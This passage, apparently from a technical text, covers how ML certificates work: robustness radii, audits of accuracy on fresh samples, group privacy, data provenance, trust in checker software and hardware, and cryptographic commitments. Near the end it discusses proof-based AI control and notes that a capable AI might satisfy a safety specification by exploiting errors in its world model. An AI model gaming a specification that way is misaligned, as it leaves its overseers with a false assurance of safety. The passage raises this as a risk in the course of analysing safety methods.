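An attacker may have altered the image before the system receives it, so the check runs on the altered image $x'$, not the original $x$. If the attacker changed the image by at most $r$, then $x$ lies within distance $r$ of $x'$, so a certified radius above $r$ at $x'$ guarantees that the network assigns $x$ and $x'$ the same class.

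Suppose an attacker can move the toy network's input by up to 0.3, and the system receives 0.65. Every input between 0.35 and 0.95 gets the answer "near", so the original input would have too.

The attacker can still make the system refuse to answer. The input 0.5 is 0.5 from the boundary, but moving it to 0.8 leaves a distance of only 0.2, so the check fails. An altered input is sure to pass only if the original has a certified radius of more than $2r$. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ was correct and certified on 46% of images at radius 0.5, and on 37% at radius 1. For attacks of size 0.5, the 37% figure better indicates how often the system is sure to give the right answer, apart from sampling error.

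### Fresh data for the audit

Accuracy and fairness across a population are averages, so an auditor has to measure them on a sample and can't establish them by checking a single input. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published cryptographic certification schemes are at least partly vulnerable to providers who choose their data to suit the audit. The cryptography in these schemes works as proved, but it only establishes a fact about the audit data, and the buyer wants to know about the population that future inputs will come from.

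Luck and colleagues therefore give a stronger definition, stated in terms of that population. Let $F$ be the property the buyer wants. Since a finite sample can't settle exactly whether a model has $F$, the definition also uses a slightly weaker property, $\tilde{F}$. Besides the usual requirements for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, a secure scheme has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** A provider whose model has property $F$ passes, except with a small probability.
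- **Relaxed soundness.** A provider whose model lacks $\tilde{F}$ fails, except with a small probability, no matter how the provider produced the model.

In their remedy, the provider commits to the model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample. This order prevents the provider from fitting the model to the sample.

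For accuracy, suppose the buyer wants an error rate of at most $t$. The auditor draws $n$ examples and accepts if the measured error rate is at most $t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is an allowance for chance (unrelated to the δ of differential privacy). The probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 0.0007. If $t$ is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to 7%, and an accepted model almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 9%. Halving $\delta$ requires four times as many examples, and a proof over a larger sample usually takes longer to produce.

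The same calculation works for the share of images that a robustness checker accepts. Published shares usually come from public test sets, which a dishonest provider can prepare for, as Voráček and Hein showed with their fake classifier. A share measured on 10,000 images drawn after the commitment would be much better evidence.

Luck and colleagues warn against reusing a sample once the provider has learned a substantial part of it. A provider who fails can also submit another bad model, and each attempt adds at most 0.0007 to the chance that one passes. After 100 attempts, that chance could reach 7%. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or use a larger sample. With 15,000 examples, the bound falls to about one in 80,000 per attempt.

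*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no test data. It repeatedly nudges the trained weights and measures how much the error on the training data rises. Models that do well on new data tend to be less sensitive to such nudges. For the image network VGG-11, a zero-knowledge proof of this measurement took 89 minutes, whereas proving the whole training run would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours. But the link to performance on new data is a correlation, so the measurement doesn't put a limit on the error rate, as a fresh sample does.

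Even a fresh sample covers only the population it came from. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images may look different, and the old audit no longer applies. The buyer can repeat the audit at intervals, or treat the certificate as having an expiry date.

### One person with many records

Differential privacy usually limits the effect of one record, but a person may have many. Suppose a person has $k$ records. Remove them one at a time to get datasets $D_0, D_1, \ldots, D_k$, each differing from the next by one record. Applying the definition twice gives

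$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

After $k$ steps, the guarantee for the whole person is

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

The table shows what this means for a model trained with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per record.

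| Records per person | ε for the person | Largest factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | δ for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.000026 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.34 |

For someone whose writing fills ten of VaultGemma's training sequences, the group-privacy formula raises the published ε of 2 to 20. The δ grows even faster, and with 20 sequences the guarantee is practically worthless. The real privacy loss may be smaller, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

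A provider can extend the guarantee from single records to whole people by defining neighbouring datasets as differing in all of one person's records. In each step of DP-SGD, the training code then adds up the gradients from a person's records and clips the total, so that the noise hides the person's whole contribution. A simpler method is to cap the number of records per person. If nobody has more than ten and ε is 0.1 per record, ε is at most 1 per person.

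Both methods require knowing which records belong to whom. A hospital has patient numbers, but web text has no equivalent, and many pages may repeat the same fact about someone.

### Where the training data came from

A proof of private training, such as Confidential-DPproof's, covers whatever data the provider committed to. If that data contains ten copies of someone's record, that person gets only the weaker guarantee that applies to a group of ten records. The proof still passes because the provider carried out every training step correctly.

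The remedy for accuracy doesn't work here, because an auditor can choose the test data but not the private training data, and there is no easy way to test privacy on a sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key. The provider would then prove that every record carries a valid signature from a different person, which would rule out copies. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data. Somebody would also have to make sure that nobody gets two keys, or a provider could invent people to sign the copies.

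Tan and colleagues assume that the training data is authentic and exclude forged data from their threat model. They suggest that trusted sources, outside authentication or additional proofs could justify this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a research paper, but a buyer needs to see one of these justifications before relying on the result.

Even a signed, committed dataset might consist of text that another model generated after training on private letters. A certificate could then correctly list a small ε for each piece of text without protecting the people who wrote the letters.

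### The checker's own software and hardware

Several of the strongest certificates rely on a proof assistant, whose kernel checks each step of a proof. A single bug in the kernel could make every result worthless. For example, if a bug let someone prove that $0 = 1$, multiplying both sides by a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ would prove that $L = 0$, and a network whose constant is zero is robust at every radius. A second, independently written kernel reduces this risk because a false proof would have to pass both.

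The compiler, which translates the checker into machine code, can also introduce errors. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by proving properties of the machine code directly, and this approach now works for much larger programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running a program compiled for ordinary PC processors, including the standard C library. Such a proof doesn't require trusting the compiler, but it does depend on an accurate description of the processor's instructions.

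The processor itself may not match that description. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A correct checker running on that chip could have accepted a false certificate. Running the checker on chips of different designs makes an undetected error of this kind much less likely. (A buyer who relies on hardware attestation has to trust the chip maker's keys as well.)

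Proving things about software now takes much less work, which should help. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude's proofs cover all possible inputs up to a size limit, rather than just a sample.

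*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the project automatically turned existing tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the programs would not fail on any input of up to 64 MB. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

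Rocq checks all 180 million lines of proof, so people need to read only the statements and the description of the processor.

This is good evidence that verified checkers are becoming practical. Marabou's C++ checker and Murray's 2,000 lines of Python have no correctness proofs, and both are of manageable size. However, most of the new proofs only rule out memory errors, and a checker without memory errors can still accept false certificates. Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows its published specification is more relevant, because a checker needs that kind of proof.

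In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about these methods but gets little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people use the term to mean very different things. A buyer should ask exactly what the proof covers.

### Cryptographic assumptions

A buyer who has the weights and runs the checker can verify a Farkas vector or Lipschitz bound without cryptography. Commitments, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems stay hard to solve.

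A standard commitment shows what can go wrong. The provider has two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, in a system where exponents count modulo a prime $q$. To commit to a value $m$, the provider picks a random $\rho$ and publishes

$$c = g^m h^\rho.$$

There is a number $s$ with $h = g^s$, but finding it should be infeasible. Anyone who found $s$ could open the commitment $c = g^{m + s\rho}$ to a different value $m'$ by choosing $\rho'$ so that $m' + s\rho'$ equals $m + s\rho$ modulo $q$.

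For example, if $q = 11$ and $s = 3$, a provider who commits to $m = 5$ with $\rho = 2$ gets the exponent $5 + 6 = 11$. The pair $m' = 2$ and $\rho' = 3$ also gives $2 + 9 = 11$, so the provider can later claim to have committed to 2. With real weights, the provider could certify one model and run another, and every proof would still pass.

This commitment would still hide $m$, because every possible value fits the same $c$. Breaking other commitments reveals the data but doesn't let the provider change it. No commitment can be unbreakable in both respects. If $c$ fits every value, a second opening exists, and the buyer is safe only because that opening is hard to find.

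On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than people had believed. The problem lies in the mathematics of the methods and not in the programs that implement them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

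The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the commitments, signatures or proofs used in model certificates. The announcement doesn't show that anyone can now forge a certificate, but a buyer can't assume that every older scheme is safe. Three days earlier, US agencies said that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

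After assessing results that Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Replacing the signature on a model certificate is the easy part. A provider also has to check what the proof system relies on, because NIST's current post-quantum standards cover signatures and the exchange of secret keys but not zero-knowledge proofs. Some proof systems need only a secure hash function, which makes them a more cautious choice.

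This is best done early, because a provider can replace an old commitment before anyone breaks it but can't recall proofs that others have already saved. If the hiding property of one of those proofs fails in ten years, the training data could leak.

### Could proofs make AI safe in general?

Some researchers want to extend proofs far beyond robustness and privacy. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that this is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument relies on the same asymmetry as proof-carrying code: a powerful AI can search for a proof, and a simple program can check it without trusting the AI. However intelligent a system is, it can't do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that refuses to run programs without the required proof.

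*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols and not the physical world. Dickson argued that a proof could at best cover a rough approximation of the world for a short time, and that the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such proofs much easier in the near term, and pointed out that an outsider can't check a claim about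 a physical machine just by reading a file, because somebody has to inspect the machine.

Defenders reply that engineers already rely on approximate models to build bridges that last. A proof that a design follows the engineering rules would be useful even if the rules are imperfect, because anyone could check it without trusting an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

This is a good answer for bridges, because their designers have long experience of how they fail, but it is less convincing for a new and very capable AI. Such a system might search for plans that satisfy the specification inside the model, and some could do so only because the model is wrong. Networks with weights chosen for the purpose already defeat certificates in a similar way, by magnifying rounding errors that the proof leaves out.

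Proofs have become easier to produce, as the optimists expected, at least for software. The 123 libraries show that AI can now produce them on a scale that was out of reach in 2024. But easier proofs don't supply a model of biology or a formula for harm, so Dickson's main objection still stands. Even "this image still shows the same digit" is hard to specify well. The case for proofs is much stronger for software, chips and machines with narrow jobs, where people can write down what should happen.

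The UK research funding agency ARIA is pursuing the larger idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. It plans to let AI systems that nobody has to trust search for proofs about software-controlled physical systems, and to accept only results that pass a simple check. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists funding for the programme as open and describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and how to fit the technology into society. Some of the wider community has moved towards a narrower goal. A newsletter that began by covering guaranteed safe AI now focuses more on AI security, as its editor explains in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025).
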